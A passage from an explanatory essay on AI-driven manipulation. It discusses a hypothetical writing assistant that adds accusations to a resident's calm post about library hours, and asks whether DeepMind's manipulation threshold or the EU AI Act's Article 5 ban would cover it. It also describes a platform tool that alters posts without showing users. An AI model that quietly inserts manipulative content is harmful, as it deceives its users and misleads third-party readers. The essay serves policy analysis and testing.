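Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the use of AI to write manipulative content for others to spread. DeepMind's safety policy has a similar limit. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains that the company has added an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, causing severe harm. The threshold applies to direct interactions between people and AI. The neighbours who read the library post never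 interact with the model, so even a model that made thousands of posts angrier could stay below the threshold.

Developers could still borrow from this method to test how many accusations an assistant adds to calm drafts, by varying the instruction from "proofread" to "persuade" to "manipulate". They could also ask readers to judge the posts, as participants judged the policies, so that the test covers people who never interact with the assistant.

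### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, mentions groups of people as well as individuals. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, cause significant harm or be likely to.

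The library post would almost certainly fall outside the ban. An unfair post about opening hours does not significantly harm a neighbour who shares it or, in most cases, the council. The resident also read the text and chose to publish it, which makes it harder to argue that the AI system used the technique on the neighbours. The Act's duties for users of AI do not apply to people whose use is purely personal and non-professional, which may include the resident. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, exclude lawful persuasion from it.

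A platform that built such a tool would have a weaker defence. It would be acting professionally, and it could not argue that users chose the changes if the tool altered their posts without showing them. The ban also covers distorting effects the company didn't intend. But a regulator would still need to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive and that significant harm was at least likely. That would be difficult if each post made its readers only slightly angrier than the facts justified.
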